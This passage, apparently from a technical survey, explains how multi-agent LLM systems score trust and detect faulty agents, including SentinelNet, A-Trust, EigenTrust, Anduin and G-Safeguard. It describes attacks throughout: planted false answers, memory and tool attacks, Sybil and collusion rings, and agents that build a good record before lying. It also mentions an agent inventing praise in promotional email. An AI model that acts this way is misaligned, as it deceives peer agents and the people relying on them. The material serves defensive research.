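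*Keep Your Receipts* (2026) warns that deleting everything downstream destroys conclusions that other evidence still supports. For example, if an inspection had independently found the bridge sound, the advice might still stand without the wrong date. But removing too little can leave the contamination in place. One cleanup the paper tested left the share of contaminated queries unchanged at 36.8%, because the damage was in derived links and summaries, not in the original facts.

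Later corrections leave more work to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a workflow, the false claim had affected 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 3.9 at the sixth step. These figures measure accumulated damage, which naturally grows with time, so they don't establish that agents become harder to persuade. Correcting more forcefully to make up for a delay may also cause problems. In the mathematical model in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), corrections that are too strong for the delay make the group's beliefs unstable, although the paper's tests on factual questions were inconclusive.

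## Weighting agents by their track record

Sometimes a group of agents has no evidence to check a claim against. For example, if two readers disagree about the year a bridge opened and the city register is missing, the coordinator can still compare how often each has been right. A trust score expresses that record as a number that determines how much weight an agent's messages get.

### From a record to a weight

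The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose what counts as success, such as reporting a date that matches the register.
2. Set a starting score for agents without a record.
3. Update the score after each task.
4. Turn the scores into weights, or exclude agents whose score falls too low.
5. Let old evidence fade, so that the score follows changes in an agent's behavior.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) puts the weights in the agents' instructions and tells the agents to follow the most trusted among them rather than the majority. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a system for agents' shared memory, blocks any agent whose score falls below 0.3 from writing or deleting entries.

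To let old evidence fade, *SGTO-MAS* (2026) calculates the new score as

λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result,

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and the latest result is the agent's compliance with its rules minus a penalty for risky behavior. If λ is 0.9, an agent with a score of 0.9 that earns 0 from then on drops below 0.5 after six rounds. If λ is 0.5, it does so after one, but a single unlucky round then also ruins an honest agent's score.

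*SuperLocalMemory* does nearly the opposite, starting every agent at a score of 1.0 and changing the score less with each new signal about the agent's behavior. By the published formula, a new agent falls below 0.3 after 27 flagged entries in a row, while an agent with 200 earlier signals and a score still at 1.0 needs about 79. This protects a good agent from bad luck, but it also gives a trusted agent that turns faulty about three times as long to do damage as a new one.

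### One trusted agent against four

Suppose the reader has reported 18 of 20 dates correctly. Its raw success rate is 0.90, but 20 tasks is a small sample. A uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimate becomes 19/22, or 0.864.

If the bridge opened in either 1937 or 1973, and an agent is right with probability *p* whichever year is true, its report has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*). Independent ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up. Each agent's weight is therefore the logarithm of its odds of being right:

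*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The reader's weight is ln(19/3), or 1.85. Four agents with a reliability of 0.6 have a weight of 0.405 each, or 1.62 together. If all four contradict the reader, the reader still outvotes them, but it has only about a 56% chance of being right. With one more mistake on its record, its weight would be 1.50 and the four would outvote it.

The result also depends on how the agents are weighted. If each agent's weight were its reliability, the four would win by 2.4 to 0.864. They would also win under log-odds weighting if there were four possible years and wrong answers were spread evenly among the three false ones. Four independent agents would then rarely pick the same wrong year, so their agreement would be much stronger evidence.

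This weighting assumes that the agents err independently. If all four copied one newspaper, their joint weight should be close to 0.41 rather than 1.62. The tests in an agent's track record should also be independent, and 20 dates read from one clearly printed table are hardly 20 separate tests of the reader.

The reader decides every vote in this group because the other four can't outweigh it even when they all agree. This works well until the reader becomes faulty. The table shows how often the group picks the right year with and without capping the reader's weight at 1.5, which lets the other four overrule it together.

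| Voting rule | Reader as reliable as its record | Reader always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | 86.4% | 0% |
| Log-odds weights, reader capped at 1.5 | 85.9% | 13.0% |
| Equal votes | 77.4% | 47.5% |

The cap has almost no downside, but it doesn't help much either. To protect against a trusted agent that fails, a system has to give up a good part of the benefit of trusting it.

### Scoring agents by their contribution

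The reader's score required someone to know which dates were right. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, grade the group's final answer and then estimate how much each agent contributed to it. Agents start with a score such as 0.5. After each question, the answer earns a reward *r* between −1 and 1, each agent receives a contribution *c*, and its score changes as follows:

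new score = old score × (1 + η × *c* × *r*),

where η is the learning rate. Take a learning rate of 0.1 and a correct answer with a reward of 1. An agent that starts at 0.5 and has a contribution of 0.4 rises to 0.5 × 1.04, or 0.52. One with a contribution of 0.1 rises to 0.505. If the answer had been wrong, with a reward of −1, they would have fallen to 0.48 and 0.495.

When the agents don't communicate, an agent's contribution can be its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in reward from adding the agent's answer, taken over every order in which the answers could be added. Calculating it requires knowing what each subset of the group would have answered, and five agents have 32 subsets. When the agents communicate, removing one would also change what the others say, so a judge model instead reads the discussion and estimates the contributions.

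The rounds that Ebrahimi and colleagues publish don't follow the printed equation. In one, the group answered wrongly and the score of an agent with a contribution of 0 rose from 0.4841 to 0.4940, although the equation would have left it unchanged. The numbers fit a rule that replaces the contribution *c* with *c* − 1/5, the difference from an equal share, at a learning rate of about 0.1. Under that rule, an agent that contributes less than an equal share gains score when the group answers wrongly.

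This can also protect the wrong agent. In another published round, the correct answer was D and the group chose C. An agent that had answered C at every step kept its score, while one that had switched to D by the end lost a little. (It had backed C earlier, so the judge may have blamed it for that.)

In the main tests, Ebrahimi and colleagues told three of five agents to introduce subtle errors. All the agents ran on small models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. With Qwen2.5 7B and randomly linked agents, giving the coordinator the scores raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.5% on school mathematics and from 17.5% to 43.0% on mathematics and statistics exams. Accuracy fell by 7 points in one of the other combinations of model and task.

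The success against a faulty majority was modest. On the exam questions, accuracy stayed near 31% with one to four faulty agents, but guessing among four options would give 25%. On the school mathematics, a plain majority vote did better than the credibility scores. Faulty agents occasionally switched to the correct answer during discussion, so the majority was not always wrong by the time of the vote.

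The method depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 cut accuracy on the school mathematics by 54%. On 50 programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often approved broken code. An honest agent solved 32% of the problems before the discussion, but the groups with credibility scores solved 12% to 16% after it. A stronger judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be better to give that judge the task directly.

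### SentinelNet: removing the lowest-ranked messages

A detector that learns in advance what misleading messages look like needs nobody to grade answers while the group works. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, train a 3-billion-parameter model to score messages in a debate, using more than 100,000 training pairs from simulated attacks. Each training example contains the question and a summary of the debate so far, a good message, a misleading message and a reference answer. Training minimizes

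−log σ(*R*(good) − *R*(misleading)) − α log σ(*R*(good) − *R*(reference)),

where *R* is the model's score for a message, σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and α sets the weight of the second term. If the good and misleading messages have equal scores, the first term is 0.69. If the good one is ahead by 2, it is 0.13, so training pushes the scores apart.

Feng and Pan intend the second term to tie scores to the facts, so that a persuasive falsehood can't score well. As written, though, the term oddly favors ranking an agent's message above the reference answer meant to anchor the scores, because it keeps shrinking as the good message's score rises above the reference's.

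In each round, every protected agent scores all the messages, puts the senders of the *k* lowest-scoring ones on its own blacklist and ignores them for the rest of the debate. It then summarizes the remaining messages and writes its reply. A blacklisted agent can still reach agents that haven't blacklisted it. The blacklist is the only lasting record, so a protected agent will blacklist a sender for one message among the *k* lowest, even if the sender's earlier messages all scored well.

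Ranking can also exclude honest agents, because some agent always ranks last. If *k* is 2 and all eight agents in a group are honest, each protected agent still stops listening to at least two of them.

In tests with five honest and three hostile agents, SentinelNet classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the question set, although the figure in the paper's summary is close to 100% within two rounds. The best rival method reached 74% to 79%. SentinelNet added only about 5% to the running time. After three rounds, the groups answered 90% to 94% of questions correctly under the weaker attacks and 83% to 88% under the stronger ones, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. The training data included none of the three stronger attacks, so the detector generalizes to some extent.

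The detector wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents. If these mistakes were independent, between a third and a half of the groups would lose at least one of their five honest agents. Feng and Pan argue that the detector would also withstand attackers that imitate good messages or introduce distortions gradually, but they didn't test this.

### Epistemic Context Learning: profiles of other agents

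An agent can also judge its peers by their past behavior. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models use this history. They showed small models two peers' answers to five past questions, with one peer always right and the other always wrong, and trained the models to answer a new question. Then they swapped the peers, so that the one with the good record now gave the wrong answer. One model's accuracy on programming problems went from 86.5% to 89.2%. Its accuracy would have dropped sharply if it had relied on the peers' records, so it had evidently learned to judge the current answers and ignore the history.

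Epistemic Context Learning forces the model to process the history by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the past questions and answers and writes a profile of its peers. In the second, it receives the profile, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. One version of the method requires the profile to name the most trustworthy peer, while the other doesn't specify what the profile must contain.

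Zhou and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning. In the version where the model names a peer, it was rewarded in the first stage for naming the right one and in the second for answering correctly. Rewarding both in a single stage lowered one model's accuracy on mathematics from 73.0% to 62.2%. That model had learned to pick the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

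The history doesn't include the correct answers, so the model has to judge which past answers were right. It can do this only as well as its own knowledge allows. On hard science questions, larger models named the reliable peer 85% to 92.5% of the time, and the small trained models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time. A random choice among the four peers would be right 25% of the time.

The table shows the models' accuracy on 90 knowledge questions when one peer was always right and three deliberately gave wrong answers. The profiles had an open format, and the models saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning. In the last column, the peer with the good record answered wrongly.

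| Model | No history | With profiles | With profiles, trusted peer now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash answered 85.6% of questions correctly without peers. Trusting the right peer therefore raised its accuracy by about 11 points, while trusting one that had started giving wrong answers lowered it by about 39. The model would do better working alone if the trusted peer gave wrong answers to more than roughly 22% of questions. GPT-5-mini gained less from the profiles but also lost less, perhaps because it kept checking the trusted peer's answers.

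These histories were unusually easy to interpret because each peer was always right or always wrong. In a more natural setup, where peers made honest errors, the gains were mostly smaller. A single question changes a score by 1.1 points in a test of this size, so small gaps between models mean little. But the damage from misplaced trust is too large to be chance, and Zhou and colleagues warn about peers that fail after a reliable start.

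### A-Trust: reading trust from attention

None of these histories would help with the first message from an unfamiliar agent. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) judge each message by how a language model processes it. When a model reads text, components called attention heads assign each earlier token (a word or part of a word) a weight that determines how much it influences what the model computes next. He, Dai and colleagues observed that untrustworthy messages received more attention than sound ones, and that different faults drew attention from different heads.

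A-Trust calculates the geometric mean of the attention weights from the last token to each token of the message. For example, weights of 0.01 and 0.04 give 0.02. It then averages this value over the model's layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 heads per layer, the result is a list of 32 numbers. Six small logistic regression models use this list to estimate the probability that the message violates each of six standards: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and language quality.

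The training data consist of more than 20,000 messages, each either sound or containing exactly one kind of fault. The defender runs the model that supplies the attention, so the method doesn't need access to the sender's model. It detected 79% to 89% of malicious messages from agents built on GPT-4o, using the attention of the much smaller Llama model.

In groups built on Llama, A-Trust detected 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions the group got right. When asked to rate the messages directly, GPT-4o detected 50% to 68% and took 11.7 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for A-Trust.

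The method is weakest on facts, which matter most for false claims. At the chosen threshold, it caught 91% of factual errors but also flagged 33% of messages that had none. If one message in twenty contained a factual error, only about 13% of its warnings would be correct. The weakness on facts isn't surprising, because "opened in 1973" reads as smoothly as "opened in 1937". He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a fact-checking model with web search, and some of the detection results depend on that model.

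A-Trust also keeps a record for each sender. In one test, the system removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. It removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but the malicious agents attacked almost constantly. An agent that lied in only half its messages would probably stay in the group. If the detector caught 84% of the lies and wrongly flagged 8% of the other messages, it would flag about 46% of the agent's messages, which is below the 80% threshold.

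Filtering messages reduced the harm considerably. In one attack on a four-agent discussion of physics questions, it cut the error rate from 74.5% to 49.1%. Also removing the malicious agent lowered the rate only slightly further, to 48.8%. Without an attack, A-Trust raised the error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 points, although the paper reports "less than 2%".

### What each method needs

The four methods require different things from a builder:

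| Method | Feedback on answers | Labeled attacks | History of the agents | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility scoring | A grade for every final answer | No | Running scores | No |
| SentinelNet | During training only | Yes | A blacklist for the current debate | A small model to train |
| Epistemic Context Learning | During training only | No | Past answers, without the correct ones | Only for training |
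| A-Trust | No | Yes, messages labeled by fault | Only for removing agents | Attention weights of the defender's model |

Credibility scoring suits work where tests or later events show whether an answer was right, such as programming with a good test suite. If a builder has examples of realistic attacks, one of the two trained detectors makes more sense, though neither can recognize a well-written false date without other knowledge. Peer profiles are the easiest to add to an existing group, because larger models can write them without training, but they are also the riskiest if a reliable agent might turn faulty.

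For the bridge briefing, these methods would help in deciding which reader's message to look at first, but none of them would replace looking up the year.

### Where records mislead

With a uniform prior, a new agent has an estimated reliability of 0.5 and a log-odds weight of 0, so if all the agents are new, no vote counts. A builder can instead start each agent with three imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. Every new agent then has an estimated reliability of 0.6, and the equal weights amount to a majority vote. Running the agents on tasks with known answers first is better. *SGTO-MAS* also corrects the scores of agents with few interactions, so that a few early successes don't give a new agent too much trust.

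Feedback from the group can make matters worse. Suppose five agents start with a reliability of 0.6, success means agreeing with the majority, and three of them are faulty and give the same false answer. After one round, the faulty agents have a reliability of 0.667, and the honest ones have 0.5 and a weight of 0. After a second round, the honest agents have 0.43 and a weight of −0.29, so their votes for 1937 now count against it. Setting negative weights to zero would prevent this, but the honest agents would still have no influence. The feedback has to come from outside the group, for example from the register or a program's tests.

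A single score can hide differences between skills. If an agent gets 90 of 100 calculations right but only 4 of 10 dates, its combined record gives a reliability of 0.85 and a weight of 1.72. Its record on dates alone gives a reliability of 0.42 and a slightly negative weight. In the AI Village, the model with the most truthful-seeming record invented praise when it wrote promotional email. *SGTO-MAS* scores agents by role, which helps if each role uses one skill. But ten dates are a small sample, and splitting the record further leaves even less evidence for each score.

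The hardest case is an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high. After 98 correct answers in 100 and then five wrong ones in a row, an agent still has an estimated reliability of 0.93 and outweighs six agents at 0.6. If old successes and failures lose 10% of their weight with each task, the estimate after the same five errors is about 0.57. But by then the group has accepted five false answers, and fading also lets the agent rebuild its reputation quickly. (An agent with a bad record may also come back under a new identity or get accomplices to vouch for it.)

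Agents left to themselves may make it easier for a teammate to earn trust and then lie. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how often an agent checked a teammate's work, using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models checked less once a teammate had proved reliable and more after it failed. That saves effort on routine work, but a lie told after a long honest record gets the least scrutiny. He and colleagues expect message-level checks to catch such an agent, but they didn't test this.

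No update rule can prevent the first such lie, because the score changes only afterward. It is safer to use the record to decide how often to check routine claims, and to check any claim where an error would have serious consequences, whoever sent it. The reader's 18 correct dates might justify skipping a check on the number of lanes, but not on the year that determines whether the city replaces a bridge.

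## Protecting trust scores from manipulation

A builder who runs all the agents in a group can score them against known answers or use a judge they choose. In an open market, where agents belong to many owners, nobody sees all of an agent's work, so most of the evidence about it comes from other agents that have dealt with it. Some of those agents may skew their reports to help a partner or hurt a rival. Peer-to-peer networks, in which computers exchange files without a central server, had this problem more than twenty years ago.

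### EigenTrust

A plain average counts a liar's ratings as much as an honest agent's. EigenTrust (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) instead weights each rating by the trust score of the agent that gave it. Because trust scores also depend on ratings, the algorithm starts with provisional scores and recalculates them in rounds.

First, each agent divides its satisfaction with every other agent by its total satisfaction. The results, called normalized local trust, add up to 1, so an agent can't gain influence by handing out more or higher ratings. In each round, every agent passes its current score on to the agents it has rated, in these proportions. A fixed share of all trust goes to a few pre-trusted agents, which the network's operator has reason to consider honest. In the form given by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, the new score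 of agent *j* is

(1 − α) × ∑ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ + α *p*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all agents *i*, *c*ᵢⱼ is the local trust that *i* places in *j*, *t*ᵢ is the current score of *i*, α is the share set aside, and *p*ⱼ is the part of that share that goes to *j*. If α is above zero, the scores always settle on the same values, wherever they start.

Four agents each start with a score of 0.25. A and B are honest, while C and D collude. A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to C, which once did good work for it. B gives all its trust to A, and C and D give all of theirs to each other. If no trust is set aside, C receives a tenth of A's score in every round, and none of it returns to A or B. After 20 rounds, A and B together hold 17% of the trust, and their share approaches zero as the rounds continue. The table shows the final scores, with α at 0.2 in the last two columns.

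| Agent | No trust set aside | Set aside for all four equally | Set aside for A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0 | 0.212 | 0.472 |
| B (honest) | 0 | 0.203 | 0.340 |
| C (colluding) | 0.5 | 0.297 | 0.105 |
| D (colluding) | 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.084 |

With A pre-trusted, the colluders get trust only through A's one good rating, which gives them 19% of the total. If they add 48 more identities that praise only each other, the group still holds 19%. If the set-aside trust is instead split equally among all agents, adding those identities raises the group's share from 58% to 97%. But the method depends on choosing the right pre-trusted agents. If the operator had picked C by mistake, the colluders would hold all the trust.

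A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows the same pattern. When malicious agents praised each other, their attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time if the trust scores started from honest pre-trusted agents, and 23.0% if every agent started with an equal share of trust. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time when agents were chosen at random, so using trust scores without a reliable starting point was worse than using none.

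### Five abuses and what it costs to stop them

In a Sybil attack, one operator runs many identities. It might register fifty readers that all report 1973 as the year the bridge opened and all vouch for each other. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, recounts two results that limit any defense. Douceur showed in 2002 that nobody can prevent such attacks under realistic assumptions without a central authority that vouches for identities. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric score, meaning one that depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are, can be immune to fake identities. EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents is not symmetric, which is why the 48 extra identities gained nothing, though it doesn't stop every Sybil attack. Its drawbacks are that someone has to choose the pre-trusted agents and that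 an honest agent with no link to them gets a score of zero. Charging a deposit for each identity also works, but it keeps out honest owners with little money.

An agent with a bad record can also return under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. If every new agent starts with an estimated reliability of 0.6, any agent whose record has fallen below that gains by registering again. The usual countermeasure is to start newcomers at the lowest possible score. Changing names then gains an agent nothing, but honest newcomers must build their scores from the minimum, and the network loses good work in the meantime. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a milder version in which a newcomer's influence grows over several reporting periods, or sooner if it puts down a deposit or proves its identity. Friedman and Resnick, in work that Prost also reviews, found that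 the network can avoid distrusting newcomers by giving out free names that can't be replaced, though someone must then make sure that no owner gets a second one.

The owners of two real agents can agree to rate each other highly, without creating any fake identities. To prevent this, a system can require proof that a job took place before accepting a rating. Confirmation from both sides isn't enough, because colluders will confirm each other's invented jobs, so Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose also auditing a random 1% to 5% of reported dealings. Another option is to give less weight to ratings within a closely connected group, but this also penalizes honest agents that often work together, such as a reader and an analyst that share every project.

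The opposite abuse is unfair blame. A rival's agents might hire the honest reader, receive the correct year and report a failure. Systems that count only positive ratings are immune to this, but they can't tell a bad agent from a new one. Other systems penalize complaints. On the programming site Stack Overflow, a user who votes an answer down loses one point of reputation. Fear of retaliation already keeps many people from giving negative feedback, and a penalty makes honest complaints even rarer. Demanding evidence is fairer, but Prost found in simulations that such a system rarely settled criticism, because the evidence was seldom available.

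In the last abuse, an agent builds a good reputation so that others will believe one valuable lie. Zhang and colleagues would require a deposit large enough that the forfeited part covers the most an agent could gain from a single attack. If a lie could earn $10,000 and a proven lie costs half the deposit, the deposit has to be at least $20,000. Few small owners could afford that. The deposit also deters lying only if someone can prove the lie, which again requires the register.

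An attacker can combine these abuses, for example by using fake identities both to praise itself and to blame others. Prost proposes tracking several signals and scoring each account by its lowest one, so that inflating one signal achieves nothing. In tests on synthetic data, networks of fake identities and rings of colluders lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale. But honest accounts were also ranked less accurately by quality, because one weak signal could pull a good account down.

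### When the agent behind a name changes

All these countermeasures depend on a name always referring to the same participant. But a language-model agent can keep its name while its owner replaces the model, rewrites the prompt or removes its search tool. If the owner of a reader that got 18 of 20 dates right switches it to a cheaper model, its record will still describe the old model's accuracy.

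Zhang and colleagues propose an identity that covers these parts. Software calculates a hash from the agent's program, its owner's identity and its configuration, which can include the model's weights, the prompt and the tool permissions. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever any of these inputs change. Each update adds a signed entry to a chain of versions. Other agents can then see that the reader has changed since it earned its record, but not whether it has become better or worse. An owner that rents a model from another company also can't include the weights in the hash, because it has no access to them.

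Proving that an agent ran its registered version is slow. In a prototype, producing a proof took roughly 40 to 50 seconds for small amounts of data and about three minutes for 16 kilobytes, while checking one took less than a tenth of a second. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest producing proofs in batches or when a dispute arises. They measured only the overhead of the proofs and didn't test whether the scheme catches agents that have secretly changed.

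It is also unclear how much an agent's record should count after its owner changes the agent. Resetting the score would punish an owner for fixing a bug, but keeping it would let an owner switch to a worse model and still benefit from the trust the better one earned. Testing the new version on tasks with known answers seems the best compromise, provided the agent can't tell the tests from real work.

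Copying makes the problem worse because an owner can start a hundred copies of a capable agent for almost no money, and each can earn a good record by doing real work. One copy can then lie and disappear while the other 99 keep operating. Attaching part of the score to the owner would make the lie count against all of them, but only if the owner can't register again under another name.

### Separate scores for separate skills

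Agents can also exploit a single trust score that covers several skills. Zhang and colleagues simulated agents that earned a good reputation in one kind of work and then deliberately did bad work in another. With a single EigenTrust score, the attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% when agents were chosen at random. Separate scores for each kind of work lowered the rate to 21.6%, about the same as choosing at random.

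With their own method, attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. It lets some trust carry over between related kinds of work and takes away an agent's deposit when someone proves fraud. Without the penalties, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time, so nearly all of the benefit came from them. The method also wrongly flagged 54.9% of honest agents, a false-positive rate too high for any real market to punish agents on that basis.

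To make up for the thinner evidence behind each separate score, Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, borrow evidence from related skills at a reduced weight. Take the earlier agent that got 4 of 10 dates and 90 of 100 calculations right. If each calculation counts a tenth as much as a date, its estimated reliability on dates is

(4 + 0.1 × 90) / (10 + 0.1 × 100) = 0.65,

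compared with 0.40 from the dates alone. This is an improvement only if agents that calculate well also tend to get dates right. In simulations with one trial per skill, very different agents and related skills, borrowing reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%. When the skills were unrelated, it made the choices slightly worse.

Xia and Wang also looked at published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. Phone, payment and music tasks each had a different best agent. Always using the agent with the best overall score would have completed 48.8% of the tasks, while using the best agent for each app would have completed 54.2%. On a harder set of tasks, choosing by app raised the average score by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

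These gains are probably overestimates. Xia and Wang picked the best agents and scored them on the same results, so choosing by app could hardly have done worse. With an average of 24 tasks per agent and app, some of the chosen agents may have been lucky. A fair test would pick the agents on one set of tasks and score them on another.

Borrowing also lets an agent use a good record in an easy skill to gain trust it hasn't earned in another. The most effective defense was to borrow nothing for an agent that has never been tested in the other skill. This made the abuse much harder but not impossible. The whole approach also requires outcomes that a program can check. For a summary or a translation, the system would have to go back to ratings from other agents, with all their problems.

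### Ranking agents by usage and payments

A market can rank agents by how much other agents use them instead of relying on ratings. Krishanamachari and Rajesh compute one score from how often agents call each other and another from how well the calls turn out, both in much the same way as EigenTrust. They then multiply the two, using an exponent to set the weight of each. They simulated 100 agents, including a group of 5 to 10 mediocre ones that kept calling each other. This group received 14% to 17% of the total score when agents were ranked by usage alone, 11% to 12% under the combined ranking, and 8% to 9% when they were ranked by results alone, so including usage helped the colluders. The simulated colluders inflated their calls but didn't lie about the results. Real colluders presumably would, and ranking by results would then lose much of its advantage.

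Payments are harder to fake than calls because they cost money, at least when the money goes to someone else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a rating system from 66.1 million payments that software agents made over 157 days. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin rates a provider separately for each buyer, starting from the providers that the buyer already pays. Suppose the buyer has paid a translation service $4, and another customer has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a new reader. This path from the buyer to the reader can carry $4, the smallest of the three amounts. A path through a fake customer that has paid the translation service one cent can carry only one cent, however much that customer pays the reader. The basic rating is the largest amount that all such paths can carry together. This rating produced ties for most buyers,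 so Ramji and colleagues also built a version that gives more weight to providers that several customers share. In either version, an attacker can't raise its rating by more than it has paid to real providers.

They tested the ratings on 813 buyers that later paid a provider they hadn't used before. The table compares the better version with two simpler rankings on how often each put the buyer's actual next choice first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to place its own provider in all 813 buyers' lists.

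| Ranking method | Next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted the next choice about as well as counting shared customers did (23.6% with a different way of weighting payments). Taking first place cost 23 times as much under Anduin as under shared-customer counting, or about 20% of what these buyers had spent. The protection is much weaker for a buyer that picks from the first 25 names, because an attacker could get into all 813 lists for $554. Taking first place with the largest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

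The limit on what an attacker can gain holds only if no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a provider that does good work until it has honest customers and then begins to lie. An honest new provider has no rating until a customer with some link to the buyer has paid it.

A payment also shows only that a buyer wanted something. In the system that Ramji and colleagues studied, the buyer pays before it receives the result, and about half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. Many of these payments therefore do not show whether the buyer was satisfied. Even repeat customers are weak evidence that a provider's claims are true. If a reader agent sells the year 1973 for a cent and no buyer checks it against the register, each sale improves the agent's rating whether or not the year is correct.

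## Finding and isolating a faulty agent

A trust score takes many tasks to build up, so within a single discussion a group may have to find a faulty agent from the messages alone before the others act on what it wrote. Graph detectors try to do this by comparing each agent's messages with those of the agents connected to it. When a detector flags an agent, other software cuts that agent's links, replaces it or corrects its messages.

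### From messages to a fault probability

Before a detector can process the message graph, a text-embedding model must turn the messages into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each agent has a vector for what it has written, and in some detectors each link also has one for the messages sent over it.

A graph neural network then combines these vectors in layers. In each layer, every agent gets a new vector, calculated from its old one and those of the agents whose messages it reads. After one layer, the analyst's vector reflects the reader's message as well as its own, and after two it also reflects what the reader had read. A final step turns each vector into a probability that the agent is faulty. The network learns the weights for these calculations from examples.

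Suppose five agents discuss when the bridge opened. The reader says 1973, and the other four lean toward 1937. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a single number stand in for each vector, near 1 for messages that support 1973 and near 0 for those that support 1937. The network has learned to compare each agent's number with the average for the agents it reads. If the two differ by *d*, the fault probability is

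1 / (1 + e^(6 − 10*d*)).

| Agent | Agents it reads | Own number | Average of the agents it reads | *d* | Fault probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Second reader, analyst | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 92% |
| Second reader | Reader, writer | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Analyst | Reader, second reader | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 8% |
| Writer | Second reader, analyst | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Editor | Analyst, writer | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

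With a cutoff of 50%, the detector flags only the reader. Before the next round, the software removes the reader's two outgoing links, to the second reader and the analyst, but the reader still receives messages.

The check has to come early. If the analyst had already accepted 1973, its number would be 1.0, and the reader would agree with one of the two agents it reads. The reader's *d* would then be only 0.45. No agent's fault probability would exceed 18%, so the detector would flag none of them.

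This rule measures disagreement, so it would flag an honest reader who had the right year if the other four were wrong. A real embedding may also fail to separate the two years, because "opened in 1937" and "opened in 1973" are nearly the same text.

### G-Safeguard: learning from labeled attacks

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network to classify every agent after every round. The network represents each agent with a vector covering its whole message history, and each link with a vector covering everything the sender has passed to that receiver. If the network flags an agent, the software removes all of that agent's outgoing links for the next round.

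The training data came from staged discussions among agents built on GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues varied how densely the agents were linked, from a fifth of the possible links to all of them. In one kind of attack, some agents were told to spread false answers to questions from CSQA (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge) or GSM8K (school mathematics). The other attacks worked through tools or put false messages into an agent's memory. Because the researchers had chosen the attackers, they could label every agent for training.

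They then measured the share of agents that behaved wrongly or maliciously after three rounds. The table gives averages of the published figures for groups built on five models, first without and then with G-Safeguard.

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, CSQA | 48% → 29% | 48% → 31% | 55% → 30% | 54% → 29% |
| False answers, MMLU | 37% → 16% | 33% → 16% | 36% → 15% | 43% → 15% |
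| False answers, GSM8K | 11% → 8% | 10% → 7% | 10% → 7% | 10% → 7% |
| Tool attack | 37% → 28% | 41% → 29% | 40% → 21% | 32% → 22% |
| Memory attack | 31% → 18% | 31% → 15% | 35% → 18% | 30% → 16% |

On CSQA, 25% to 28% of the agents were wrong before they had read any messages, and the error rate with G-Safeguard was about 30%. G-Safeguard therefore removed most of the damage that came from discussion. On school mathematics, discussion did little damage, so G-Safeguard had little to remove.

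The averages for tool attacks don't show how much the results differed between models. In groups built on GPT-4o-mini, the share fell from 26–48% to about 3–4%. In groups built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four arrangements. The network had learned from GPT-4o-mini's messages, and what it learned may not apply to how another model behaves under this attack.

It carried over better to larger groups. A network trained on groups of eight agents worked on groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. After three rounds, the network had lowered the share of agents behaving wrongly from 26% to zero in a group of 20, from 51% to 12% in a group of 65, and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80.

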